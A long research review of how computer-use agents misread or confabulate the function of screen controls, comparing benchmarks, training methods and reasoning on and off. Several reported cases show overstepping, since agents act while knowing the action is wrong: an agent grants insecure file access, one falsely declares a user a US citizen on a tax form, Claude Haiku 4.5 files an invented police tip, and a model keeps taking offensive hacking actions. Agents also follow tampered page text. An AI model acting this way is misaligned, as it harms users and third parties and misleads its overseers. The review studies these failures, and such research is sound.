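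The Reflective prompt's effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On ambiguous tasks, it cut Claude Opus 4's rate from 56.7% to 20.0% and GPT-4.1's from 80.0% to 40.0%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 76.6% to 90.0%. GPT-5's bad intentions became less common, falling from 86.6% to 73.3%, but it carried them out in 16 of the 30 tasks, compared with 15 without the prompt.

This is the closest BLIND-ACT comes to varying the amount of reasoning, but it is quite different from raising a model's reasoning-effort setting, which lets the model reason for longer without telling it which mistake to avoid.

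The researchers also read the runs of three models to see whether the agent had noticed the problem. GPT-4.1 failed to notice it in 67 of its 76 failures, Claude Sonnet 4 in 52 of 59, and o4-mini in 67 of 78. So in about seven of every eight failures, the trace showed no sign of doubt for the agent to act on. Across five models, the bad intention in ambiguous tasks appeared early, on average between the second and third steps, and the agents spent most of the remaining steps carrying it out.

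### Whether the stated explanation drives the click

In the remaining eighth of the failures, the agent saw the problem and went ahead anyway. One user asked o4-mini to protect confidential files by giving everyone on the computer full access to them. Under the Contextual prompt, the agent wrote that this was insecure, recommended a setting that would give only the owner access, and then typed the command for full access. Shayegani and colleagues call this a thought-action disconnect.

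In a similar case, an international student asked Claude Opus 4 to fill in a tax form so as to owe as little as possible. The agent understood the "U.S. Citizen" toggle and noted that the student was not a US citizen, but switched it on anyway because that would lower the tax. The researchers class this case separately, as putting the user's request above everything else, because the justification appears in the agent's trace.

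If a correct account of a control can fail to stop a bad action, a false account may not be what causes one. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured how often reasoning and action come apart in agents that operate phones. The test data record the correct action for each step. An evaluator model reads the agent's trace *c*, together with the screen and any history the agent had, and predicts *f(c)*, the action that the trace implies. Comparing *f(c)* and the agent's actual action with the correct one gives four outcomes:

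| | Action correct | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trace implies the correct action | Ideal | Execution gap |
| Trace implies another action | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

Dong and colleagues tested six open models from the AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl families on three sets of phone tasks. Execution gaps occurred in 2.3% to 21.8% of steps, and reasoning gaps in 2.1% to 10.6%. In 14 of the 18 model and task-set combinations, the reasoning trace was right more often than the action.

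GUI-Owl-7B had the largest execution gap, on a set of tasks in Chinese apps. Dong and colleagues attribute such gaps to the difficulty of turning a correct plan into a precise action on an unfamiliar screen. By that explanation, they are mostly grounding failures, like the click in the warehouse program that misses Export.

In a reasoning gap, an agent takes the right action after writing a trace that points to a different one. These cases bear more directly on whether the trace matters, because the agent can't have been following it. On the same Chinese apps, AgentCPM-GUI had a reasoning gap of 8.1% and an execution gap of 2.3%. Dong and colleagues suggest that training on similar screens taught it shortcuts from screen to action that bypass its reasoning.

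That may be right, but the measurements are too noisy to establish it. On traces where two human annotators agreed with each other, the evaluator matched their judgment 77% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent and the task set. For AgentCPM-GUI on the Chinese apps, the evaluator was wrong about 17% of the time, twice the reasoning gap it was meant to detect.

Some reasoning gaps are trivial. In one published example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B was trying to leave the health section of a news app and wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, but it pressed the phone's own back button. That matched the recorded answer, so the step counts as a correct action with faulty reasoning, although either button would presumably have worked.

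Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Among UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, both gaps shrank as the models grew. Dong and colleagues report that the execution gap stayed above 10% even in the largest model, which seems inconsistent with the 9% they give for the 7-billion-parameter versions on the same tasks. All of these agents are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

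A step where a confabulated explanation leads to a bad click would count as "both wrong" and would not appear in either gap. Going by the published rates, between 7% and 29% of steps fall into this category. It also includes steps where the trace implies one wrong action and the agent takes a different one, so its rate does not measure how often false explanations and bad clicks occur together.

While UI-TARS-1.5-7B was looking for the best-rated table lamp on a shop's website, a pop-up offering a discount appeared. The model wrote that the pop-up would interfere with browsing and clicked to close it. The recorded next step was a click near the top of the page.

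A match like this has two possible explanations. The false account may cause the click, in which case the agent would have acted differently had it described the control correctly. Or the model may already be likely to click and write an account that fits. In the warehouse example, the description "the arrows refresh the view" makes clicking the icon a sensible way to carry out the instruction. The trace comes before the click in both cases, so the order of the text doesn't show which explanation is right.

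Extended reasoning could prevent a mistaken click if the model's explanation of the control causes the click, since the model would have more chance to correct the explanation first. If the model already favours the click and the explanation only fits it, longer reasoning may just produce a more detailed justification for the same click.

One experiment that could help show whether an agent relies on its explanation of a control is to interrupt it after it writes "the arrows refresh the view", replace that sentence with "the arrows overwrite the local records", and let it continue. If the agent still clicks, it was not relying on its explanation. If it doesn't click, the result is harder to interpret, because the replacement gives the agent new information. That result would show that such a sentence can affect whether the agent clicks, but not that the agent's original sentence did.

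Another experiment would show the agent the same unlabelled icon under two different requests, such as fetching the latest records and sending in the morning's counts. If the agent explains the icon as "download" in the first case and "upload" in the second, its explanation depends on the request. Researchers with access to the model's internal probabilities could also measure how strongly it favours the click before it writes any explanation.

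Anthropic has run something like the first experiment in another setting. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers hacking exercises that ran on the real internet by mistake, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was no simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This is only one transcript, and it concerns hacking, but in it a recent model's stated view of its situation changed while its behaviour stayed much the same.

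BLIND-ACT's prompting results are consistent with the Reflective prompt making Claude Opus 4 safer by improving its reasoning, but also with the prompt changing the model's actions directly while its reasoning changed alongside them.

### Reports from users and developers

Reports from ordinary use confirm that agents take unwanted actions, but they contain little information about why. For *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched Reddit for complaints about products such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Computer Use, kept 221 of 1,850 posts, and interviewed 14 people who had used such agents. Their examples of unintended consequences include buying the wrong item or quantity and sending messages to the wrong person.

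The researchers sort the failures by stage. Before acting, agents misread instructions, broke tasks down badly or lacked knowledge they needed to plan. While acting, they operated the wrong elements, failed to locate the right ones or could not adapt when a page changed. A false belief about a control could cause several of these failures. But users mostly see the result, and a wrong purchase looks the same whether the agent misunderstood a button or clicked it while aiming for the one beside it.

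The posts can't be used to estimate a failure rate either, because the search terms included "mistake" and "fault". To deal with the problem, some people in the posts watch the agent and step in, some limit what they hand over to it, and some run it on an isolated system.

Developers can read the agent's trace, so their incident reports could in principle be more informative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in the police tip form,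 claiming to have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description.

The model made up the sighting, but it did not give a false explanation of a control. A model that knew exactly where the form would send its text could have written the same thing.

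## Agents trained to check the screen before they act

In most of the BLIND-ACT failures, the agent's trace showed no sign of noticing anything wrong. One remedy is to make the agent describe the screen before it chooses an action. Prompting alone may not help much, since requiring models to list every element first raised their GUI-HalluBench scores by only about two points. Two research groups instead trained agents to reason in a fixed order, and these agents made far fewer errors.

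Both groups trained small open models from 2024 and 2025. Most of their test tasks depend on information the agent could have read off the screen. The results are therefore better evidence about misreading and carelessness than about how agents handle controls whose function they have no way of knowing.

### Toggles that are already in the right position

If a phone's wifi is already on and the user asks an agent to turn it on, the agent should leave the switch alone. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the state control benchmark, which tests agents on such cases.

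The researchers started with phone screenshots from six public collections, keeping those that came with instructions such as "turn on" or "disable". Software marked the clickable elements. Two vision-language models, Qwen-2-VL-72B and GLM-4V, then separately labelled each element by whether it was a toggle, what it controlled and whether it was on. The researchers kept the 40,918 toggles that both models labelled the same way. They paired each toggle with two instructions, one that requires a click and one that the toggle's current state already satisfies. This gave 81,836 samples, with 8,184 for testing and the rest for training.

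An agent makes a false negative error if it declares the task finished when the toggle is in the wrong state. It makes a false positive error if it clicks a toggle that is already in the correct state, which switches it to the wrong one. A necessary click counts as correct only if it lands on the toggle or very close to it. The table gives percentages for the nine agents without any extra prompting.

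| Agent | Correct overall | Click required: clicked | Click required: hit the toggle | No click required: clicked | No click required: hit the toggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-VL-72B | 66.42 | 96.21 | 53.89 | 20.67 | 6.33 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 64.08 | 95.38 | 60.04 | 30.69 | 11.07 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 54.14 | 97.58 | 49.32 | 40.37 | 12.63 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 53.57 | 94.99 | 48.97 | 39.15 | 14.66 |
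| UI-TARS-7B | 47.45 | 94.33 | 54.94 | 48.29 | 17.62 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 43.95 | 98.51 | 52.10 | 64.10 | 28.67 |
| GPT-5 | 37.05 | 91.91 | 15.30 | 36.14 | 3.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 30.25 | 98.85 | 21.87 | 60.14 | 9.31 |
| GPT-4o | 27.17 | 97.04 | 6.60 | 48.83 | 2.39 |

Five of the nine agents, including GPT-5, got fewer than half the samples right. Qwen-2-VL-72B scored highest, but it had an advantage because it had helped write the labels. All nine agents were biased towards clicking. They nearly always clicked when the task required it, but they also clicked in 21% to 64% of cases where they should have done nothing.

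Poor grounding explains much of GPT-5's low score. It chose correctly between clicking and stopping 75% of the time, but only about one in six of its necessary clicks hit the toggle. The three commercial models used a prompt written for UI-TARS, which may not have suited them.

For every agent, unnecessary clicks hit the toggle less often than necessary clicks did. Some of the unnecessary clicks may have been aimed at something else on the screen, so their rate probably overstates how often an agent meant to flip a toggle that was already set correctly.

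The scores also don't show what an agent believed when it clicked. In one published run, OS-Atlas-7B was asked to turn on wifi that was already on. It misread the switch as off, clicked it, and then kept switching the wifi on and off without finishing the task. This was a misreading rather than a confabulated explanation, because the switch's true state was visible.

### Prompts, and telling the agent the answer

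Wu and colleagues' conclusion that prompting brings no fundamental improvement seems too harsh, at least for unnecessary clicks. When the prompt told agents to compare the current state with the desired one and to click only if they differed, GPT-5's rate of unnecessary clicks fell from 36% to 15%, and GUI-R1-7B's from 40% to 16%. The rates for Qwen-2-VL-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B hardly changed. GPT-5's overall score still rose only to 46%, because the prompt barely improved GPT-5's aim when it clicked.

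In another test, the researchers told six of the agents whether the toggle was on or off. This reduced Qwen-2-VL-72B's unnecessary clicks from 21% to 8%, but OS-Atlas-7B's only from 64% to 62%. Because OS-Atlas-7B still usually clicked when it had been told that the toggle was already in the state the user wanted, a false belief about the toggle probably didn't cause most of its unnecessary clicks. A more likely cause is a habit learned in training, where a click would usually follow an instruction about a toggle.

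Giving UI-TARS-7B the true state also helped little. A prompt that guided it through the comparison reduced its unnecessary clicks from 48% to 27.5%, and adding the true state to that prompt reduced them only slightly further, to 26.6%.

### Training agents to compare the two states

Wu and colleagues therefore trained agents to make the comparison, a method they call State-aware Reasoning. The agent writes out three steps before it acts:

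1. It reads the toggle's current state from the screenshot.
2. It infers the desired state from the user's instruction.
3. It compares the two, and clicks only if they differ.

The researchers trained four agents on traces in this form, along with ordinary phone tasks to preserve their other skills. Overall scores rose from 44% to 80% for OS-Atlas-7B, from 47% to 78% for UI-TARS-7B, from 54% to 78% for GUI-Owl-7B and from 64% to 79% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B. The paper's claimed gain of more than 30 points holds for two of the four. Unnecessary clicks fell to between 2.5% and 3.7%. Most of the remaining errors were clicks that missed the toggle, which the trained agents hit in only 59% to 63% of the cases that required it.

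These scores depend on labels that models wrote. The researchers checked 200 samples by hand and found that 92.5% of the function labels and 91% of the state labels were right. A wrong state label reverses which answer is scored as correct for both of a toggle's instructions. An agent that read every toggle correctly would therefore agree with the labels on whether to click only about 91% of the time, but the trained agents agreed about 96% of the time. The check was small, so the true accuracy of the labels could be as high as 95%. Still, training may have taught the agents some of the labelling models' mistakes, which were then scored as correct in the test.

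To find out which steps mattered, the researchers trained versions of OS-Atlas-7B with one step left out. Before training, the model made unnecessary clicks 64.1% of the time. This fell to 16.0% after training without the first step, 14.4% without the second, and 3.5% with all three. Most of the improvement therefore came without the first step, which requires the model to state what the toggle looks like, but adding that step removed almost four fifths of the remaining unnecessary clicks.

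This is good evidence that writing down an observation can prevent errors, at least when the answer is visible and the agent has practised on tens of thousands of similar cases. The comparison does not show how much written reasoning contributes overall, because every trained version wrote some reasoning. A version trained to output only the action would have shown how many errors practice alone can prevent.

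The benefits varied more between agents on 20 tasks in a live Android emulator. OS-Atlas-7B's score rose from 2 to 11 and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's from 4 to 8.5 (a half-finished task earned half a point), but UI-TARS-7B's rose only from 7 to 8. Live tasks also require an agent to find the right settings page, which may be where UI-TARS-7B failed. Controls with more than two possible settings are also difficult. *FineState-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, describes reliably setting controls to an exact state as still challenging.

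### Observe, orient, decide, act

In their HalluClear project, Jin and colleagues trained agents to follow a more general routine, adapted from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making from military strategy. The agent first describes the layout, state and main elements of the screen. It then relates them to the user's goal and its earlier steps, and decides what to do. In a shopping task, for example, the agent notes that an item is second-hand and costs $209, compares this with a price it found earlier on another site, and decides to add the item to the cart.

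After writing the action, the agent writes a check of its reasoning and a summary for the next step. The check comes too late to change that action, though the surrounding software could in principle refuse to carry out an action that failed the check.

The researchers count only avoidable errors as hallucinations and sort them into eight types. The first four concern perception and the last four reasoning. The examples come from their cases.

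| Type | What the agent gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot state | The condition of the screen as a whole | It acts while the page is still loading |
| Element existence | Whether an element is there | It clicks a back arrow in an empty corner |
| Element attribute | An element's appearance, function or way of working | It taps a button when it should move a slider |
| Element relation | Where an element is, or how it relates to others | It clicks empty space beside the menu icon it wanted |
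| Instruction | The instruction for the current step | Told to click the first slide, it opens the settings |
| Context | Consistency with its history, its permitted actions or its own reasoning | It decides on one action and outputs another |
| Logic | The steps of an argument | It goes back to find meeting details, though going back does not lead to them |
| Fact | Knowledge of the world outside the interface | It takes Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris |

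A confabulated explanation of a control would normally count as an element attribute error, because the agent is wrong about what the element does. That type also includes mistakes about appearance and about whether to tap, hold or drag, so there is no separate rate for false accounts of function. Jin and colleagues exclude invented facts about interfaces from the "fact" type, which they restrict to general knowledge because almost any error could otherwise qualify.

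One of the "fact" cases comes close to confabulation, although it concerned a web address rather than a control. The agent had to paste an address that it had copied earlier, but the record of its previous steps did not include the address, so the agent made one up from text on the screen.

### How much the routine helped

Three models judged whether each response contained a hallucination. To choose them, the researchers labelled a set of responses by hand, allowing up to three acceptable hallucination types for each, and tested seven candidates on it. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, named an acceptable type 81.4% of the time and correctly judged whether there was any hallucination 89.8% of the time. The other two, Seed-1.8 and Qwen3-VL, named an acceptable type 68.8% and 60.0% of the time.

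These accuracies may be somewhat inflated. When several candidates disagreed with a label, the researchers reviewed it and could add the candidates' answer if every researcher found it reasonable. This may have corrected mistakes, but it also moved the labels towards the answers of the models being tested.

The hallucination rate is the share of responses in which the judge found a hallucination serious enough to affect the action. If an agent invents something harmless and still acts correctly, the response counts as free of fatal hallucination. The next table gives the rates, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash, for the original models and for models trained in four different ways.

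| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.54 | 54.46 | 41.27 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.17 | 34.01 | 35.80 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 35.81 | 30.90 | 29.98 |
| Fine-tuning with the OODA routine | 29.33 | 26.91 | 29.13 |
| Fine-tuning with the OODA routine, and reinforcement learning | 24.98 | 21.28 | 21.73 |

With the full training, the rate fell by more than half for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GUI-Owl-7B and by nearly half for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The rate also fell substantially for all three models when the other two judges scored them, so the direction of the result does not depend on Gemini.

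The routine accounts for only part of the improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate by 18 points, more than half of the total. The fairest estimate of the routine's own effect is a reduction of 7 to 11 points, based on comparing versions that went through the same stages of training with and without it.

Even those versions may differ in more than the order of their reasoning. Qwen3-VL-MAX, a much stronger model, wrote the structured traces, and the small models could have learned about interfaces from them. The researchers also did not test an original model that followed the routine without training. So the 7 to 11 points are an estimate of what learning from those traces adds, and a model that only writes more before acting might gain less.

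The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers measured them on error-prone tasks. If they picked tasks that the original models happened to fail, those models would probably have done better on a second attempt, and the trained models could have gained from the same effect. That can't explain the differences between the trained versions, which all faced the same tasks.

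The measure also counts poor aim along with invented content. A click that misses its target usually counts as an element relation error, the most common type for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The full training raised that model's accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2, a grounding test, from 77% to 87%, and better aim alone would have lowered its hallucination rate. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's most notable weakness was ignoring the instruction for the current step. Training could have fixed much of both problems without making the agents less likely to invent a function for an unfamiliar icon.

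### Whether the observation has to be true

A required description of the screen can be false. In the reinforcement learning stage, Jin and colleagues gave a response up to four points when the correct action was a click: two for following the required format, one for choosing to click and one for clicking in the right place. No points depended on whether the description was true. An agent in the warehouse program could write "the toolbar has a refresh icon", click that icon and earn full marks if the click matched the recorded answer, whether or not it was a refresh icon.

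*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a consistency reward that penalises an agent for writing "type" in its trace and then clicking. Such a reward would not catch a misdescribed icon either, because an agent that clicks the icon for the reason it gave is still consistent.

Outside computer use, there is strong evidence that models invent details to fill such gaps. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as one about a fracture in a chest X-ray, and gave them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind that test designers often add, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and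 ones based on real images, so reading the trace would not expose the problem.

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in 14 models, which answered without relevant visual evidence in 57% to 75% of cases. Computer-use agents are usually better off, because they have a screenshot and lack only the meaning of something in it. The risk is more direct when a screenshot fails to load.

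Training can reduce this kind of confabulation. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training models to decline stopped them from describing blank images, though they then also declined some valid ones. The models still made some things up when shown a real image of the right kind that was not the one they were asked about. An unfamiliar icon on a real screen seems closer to that harder case, since the screen gives the agent plenty to describe and lacks only the fact it needs.

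Agents can also report something false about a screen they can read. Many receive a text version of the page, such as its accessibility tree, along with the screenshot. In *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one value in the text version and left the screenshot unchanged. In one case, a button was labelled "Reservations" in the screenshot and "Budget Truck" in the text version.

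The seven models tested read such labels correctly 85% to 93% of the time from the screenshot alone. When they also had the altered text, they gave its false value for 30% to 75% of the labels they had read correctly. GPT-5.4, the most recent model in the test, did so for 51%. Two people who received the same screenshots and text gave the false value 3% of the time.

Mismatches like this also occur without tampering. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures in agent software to evidence that did not match the live interface or to missing checks on it. In one of these failures, a browser agent reported an interface change that had not happened.

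Telling GPT-5.4 to treat the screenshot as authoritative cut the share of false values in its stated beliefs from 51% to 5%. The same kind of instruction had very little effect on actions. In a separate test, four open models had to act by choosing an element from the altered text, and they followed the false text in 93% to 98% of cases without the instruction and in 92% to 97% with it. These results suggest that correcting what an agent writes about the screen may not correct what it does. However, the two tests used different models, so they don't show that one agent would describe the screen correctly and then click wrongly.

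Checking the screen a second time helped more. Zhang and colleagues' software cropped the screenshot to the element the agent had chosen and prompted the model to check whether it matched the goal. If it did not, the software searched the other elements for one that did. This reduced the error rate on altered text from nearly 100% to between 56% and 75%, and required about two extra queries per action. The method works only when the screenshot contains the answer, so it would not have helped in the warehouse example.

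## The same agents with reasoning switched on and off

The toggle experiments included no trained agent that acted without writing any reasoning. A more direct test is to give one model the same tasks with its reasoning phase turned off and then on. Several groups have run this test or something close to it, but they scored actions and click positions, not whether the model's explanation of a control was true.

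### Two phone agents in early 2025

Zhang, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on phone tasks with and without reasoning. They ran the same Claude model with its thinking mode off and on, using a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. For Gemini, they compared the ordinary model with a separate experimental "Thinking" release, so other differences between the two could also affect the results. Both models are now many releases old, and 1,024 tokens is a short reasoning trace by current standards.

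One test used 500 tasks from AndroidControl. The agent sees a single screen from a recorded demonstration and predicts the next action, which counts as correct if it matches the recording. The researchers tried four prompts, which gave the agent the overall task, an instruction for the current step, both, or the overall task with a list of earlier actions.

Reasoning changed the scores very little. They rose by 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points in seven of the eight comparisons and fell by 0.4 in the eighth. The largest gain was Claude's, from 59.4% to 63.8%, when the prompt contained only the instruction for the current step. On average, Claude gained 2.3 points and Gemini 0.75.

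Results moved a good deal in both directions, which these averages don't show. The next table gives totals across the four prompts, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Result over about 2,000 attempts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without reasoning | 948 | 925 |
| Fixed (right only with reasoning) | 113 | 162 |
| Broken (right only without reasoning) | 67 | 147 |
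| Wrong with and without reasoning | 872 | 765 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the benefits and drawbacks of reasoning cancel out. That fits Gemini's results but understates the benefit for Claude. Reasoning fixed more of Claude's attempts than it broke under all four prompts. With the step instruction alone, it fixed 27 and broke 5, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Chance could much more easily explain Gemini's 162 fixed and 147 broken. A model often answers differently when rerun, so a second run without reasoning would have shown how many of these changes would have happened anyway.

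The models also differed on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in a live emulator, where the agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Claude completed more tasks with reasoning in all three agent set-ups, and in the best of them its success rate rose from 55.2% to 64.7%. It gained on easy and medium tasks but hardly at all on hard ones. Gemini's success rate fell with reasoning by 2.5 to 3.5 points in each set-up.

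### What went wrong in the broken attempts

The researchers examined all 67 AndroidControl cases that Claude got right without thinking but wrong with thinking. They read its reasoning in each case and assigned the failure to one cause.

| Cause | Attempts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scoring | 32 | The action was reasonable but did not match the recording |
| Single-screen input | 10 | The agent could not see earlier screens that it needed |
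| Unclear instruction | 8 | The task was vague or ambiguous |
| Limited comprehension | 7 | The reasoning misinterpreted the screen |
| Inconsistent answer | 6 | The reasoning was right but the action did not follow it |
| Other | 4 | Bad aim, bad reasoning or an invented action |

So the benchmark was at fault in 50 of the 67 cases and the model in 17. Zhang and colleagues did not make the same check on the 113 attempts that reasoning fixed. The scoring must have been equally strict there, so in some of those attempts the model's answer may have been acceptable both times and matched the recording the second time by chance.

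Some of the ten single-screen cases look like good behaviour. After reasoning, Claude sometimes tried to go back and check whether an earlier condition of the task had been met. The recorded demonstration moved forward at that point, so the check counted as an error. An agent that hovered over the unlabelled icon in the warehouse program would also fail this kind of test if the person who recorded the demonstration already knew the icon and clicked it.

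A false account of a control would most likely fall under the category of limited comprehension, which covers seven attempts in 2,000. That count includes only errors that appeared when reasoning was switched on. If Claude misunderstood a control both with and without reasoning, the attempt is among the 872 that nobody read.

One of the four remaining cases is close to a false account, though of an action rather than a control. Claude correctly worked out that it had to scroll down to see more of the page, but wrote "scroll up" in both its reasoning and its answer. It may have been thinking of the finger, which moves up the screen when the page scrolls down. In another case, it chose an action for returning to the home screen that was not on the list of permitted actions.

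### Long reasoning and bad aim

The study's largest drops in accuracy came on ScreenSpot, a grounding test. With reasoning on, Gemini's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 23.3% when the answer had to be a centre point. Claude's fell from 27.5% to 11.4% when the answer had to be a box, but rose from 6.4% to 15.0% for centre points. Almost all the new errors were wrong coordinates.

These errors nearly disappeared on AndroidControl, where the agents also received a text list of the elements on the screen and their positions. This suggests that the reasoning models had usually picked a sensible control but failed to write down where it was.

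In *UI-AGILE*, Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in versions of Qwen2.5-VL that they trained by reinforcement learning on about 9,000 examples. Versions that answered directly were slightly better at locating controls than versions that reasoned at length, and took half as long to train. But they were much worse at the rest of an agent's job, such as deciding whether to click or type.

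As a compromise, the training rewards thoughts of moderate length on grounding tasks and does not restrict length on other tasks. The reward is highest within a target range of lengths and falls smoothly to zero on either side. The model receives it only if its click lands inside the right control, and it gets a small bonus if the thought ends properly, for instance with a full stop. As in HalluClear's training, the reward does not depend on whether the thought is true.

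In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how accuracy varied with response length. They fine-tuned small Qwen2.5-VL models on 81,000 steps from phone and web tasks, with reasoning traces that averaged 210 tokens per step. Most earlier collections had under 100, and several had none. They then sampled many responses on ScreenSpot-v2 and grouped them by length in 30-token bins. Accuracy fell as responses got longer, for both the original and the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models produced many responses of more than 250 tokens, and these were particularly inaccurate.

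This correlation alone does not show that longer responses cause the misses. A small or oddly placed control may be harder to hit and may also take more words to discuss. Comparing long and short responses to the same request would address this.

The stronger evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-VL-3B in three ways on the same data:

- With reasoning. The model learns to write the full trace and then the action.
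- Without reasoning. The researchers delete the trace and keep the action.
- Grounding only. The model learns to predict coordinates from a description of the target.

Grounding-only training improved accuracy a little, training without reasoning lowered it a little, and training with long traces lowered it substantially. Yang and colleagues conclude that very long reasoning is the main cause of the drop. But the version trained with long traces differs from the one trained without reasoning in both its training and what it writes during the test, and the training may be the larger part of the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in a response the same weight, so when the trace is long, the few tokens that hold the coordinates contribute little to what the model learns.

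Their remedy supports this reading. It mixes examples with and without traces, and it changes the weights. If *c* is the trace, *a* the action apart from its coordinates, and *g* the coordinates, the training loss for one step is

−[log *p*(*c*) + α₁ log *p*(*a*) + α₂ log *p*(*g*)] / (|*c*| + α₁|*a*| + α₂|*g*|)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each part, given what comes before it, and the vertical bars count tokens. Setting both α₁ and α₂ to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose the trace has 210 tokens, the action 40 and the coordinates 10. The coordinates then carry about 4% of the weight, and raising α₂ to 10 increases their share to about 29%. With this method and a further stage of reinforcement learning, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter GUI-Libra models completed 15.6 and 12.2 percentage points more AndroidWorld tasks than the models they started from. An agent can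 evidently learn to reason at length without losing its aim.

None of this is evidence that long reasoning produces false beliefs about controls. In grounding tests, the model is told which control to find, so the tests mostly don't measure whether it can work out what an unfamiliar control is for. An agent that mistakes the cylinder icon in the warehouse program for a refresh button will lose the morning's counts if it clicks the icon, but not if it misses.

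How these training traces are produced may matter more for confabulation than their length. Yang and colleagues gave a stronger model the screen and the recorded action, and had it write the reasoning. The model could choose a different action if it had good reason to. Filters then removed steps where the target named in the response did not match the recorded click. A wrong account of what the target does would pass that check if the click was in the right place. To train GUI-Owl-1.5, Xu and colleagues also had a language model write thoughts for actions that had already been taken.

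Such examples give a small model thousands of fluent reasons written for clicks that had already been chosen. The model could learn from them to produce a fluent reason for whatever it is likely to click, but neither group tested for this.

### Thinking and non-thinking models in 2026

Among more recent agents, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and GUI-Owl-1.5 models come in pairs, with an "instruct" variant, which answers directly, and a "thinking" variant, which reasons first. Alibaba trains the two separately, so the comparison is less clean than turning reasoning on and off in a single model, but they share a size and an origin. The table shows scores that Xu and colleagues report for five pairs, with the instruct variant first. The first two tests consist of whole tasks on live Ubuntu and Windows desktops. ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding on high-resolution screens from professional software.

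| Model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.9 / 33.9 | 28.8 / 24.1 | 54.6 / 46.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32.6 / 41.0 | 30.9 / 42.9 | 57.9 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.6 / 38.1 | 28.9 / 32.1 | 62.0 / 61.8 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 52.3 / 52.9 | 31.7 / 35.1 | 71.1 / 57.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 56.5 / 56.0 | 44.8 / 44.1 | 72.9 / 57.0 |

All five thinking variants were worse at grounding, although the difference was less than one point for the two largest Qwen models. Thinking improved the larger Qwen models' scores on whole tasks by up to 12 points. GUI-Owl-1.5, which already had extensive training on interfaces, gained little on OSWorld at either size.

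Thinking helped GUI-Owl-1.5 more on the web. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.9% without thinking and 78.1% with it. Xu and colleagues credit thinking with a larger rise, to 82.1%, but the 32-billion-parameter model got that score, so the rise also includes the effect of size.

Much of the lost clicking accuracy returns when the software crops the screenshot around the model's first guess and has the model try again on the enlarged part. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised the thinking version of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B from 57.0% to 72.4% and the instruct version from 72.9% to 80.3%, which halved the gap between them. Lian and colleagues also cropped ScreenSpot-Pro screens to a smaller area around the target, which raised the accuracy of an older agent, UGround-V1-7B, from 31.6% to 56.0%. They used the known answer to choose the crop, which a real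 agent couldn't do, but the gain shows how much these models miss on a crowded screen.

Two results in the same report are more directly relevant to false accounts of controls, and both are unfavourable to thinking. The first comes from OSWorld-G, a grounding test that includes some requests for things that are not on the screen. A model should refuse these requests. The instruct version of GUI-Owl-1.5-32B refused 70.4% of them, and the thinking version refused 5.6%. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the figures were 42.6% and 22.2%.

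The percentages fit a total of 54 such requests, which would mean that the larger model went from 38 correct refusals to three. Even with so few items, a fall that large can't be chance. When the test's instructions were reworded, the same model went from 68.5% to 5.6%.

The cause of the fall is much less clear. The instruct variant may have had more practice with the impossible requests in Alibaba's grounding data. The thinking variant may also word its refusals in a way that the scoring software does not recognise. Or a model that reasons about where the missing control should be may come to accept some other element in its place. Reading the reasoning traces would help to decide between these explanations. Writing more does not always have this effect, since on GUI-HalluBench a prompt to list the elements of the screen made models slightly better at rejecting absent controls.

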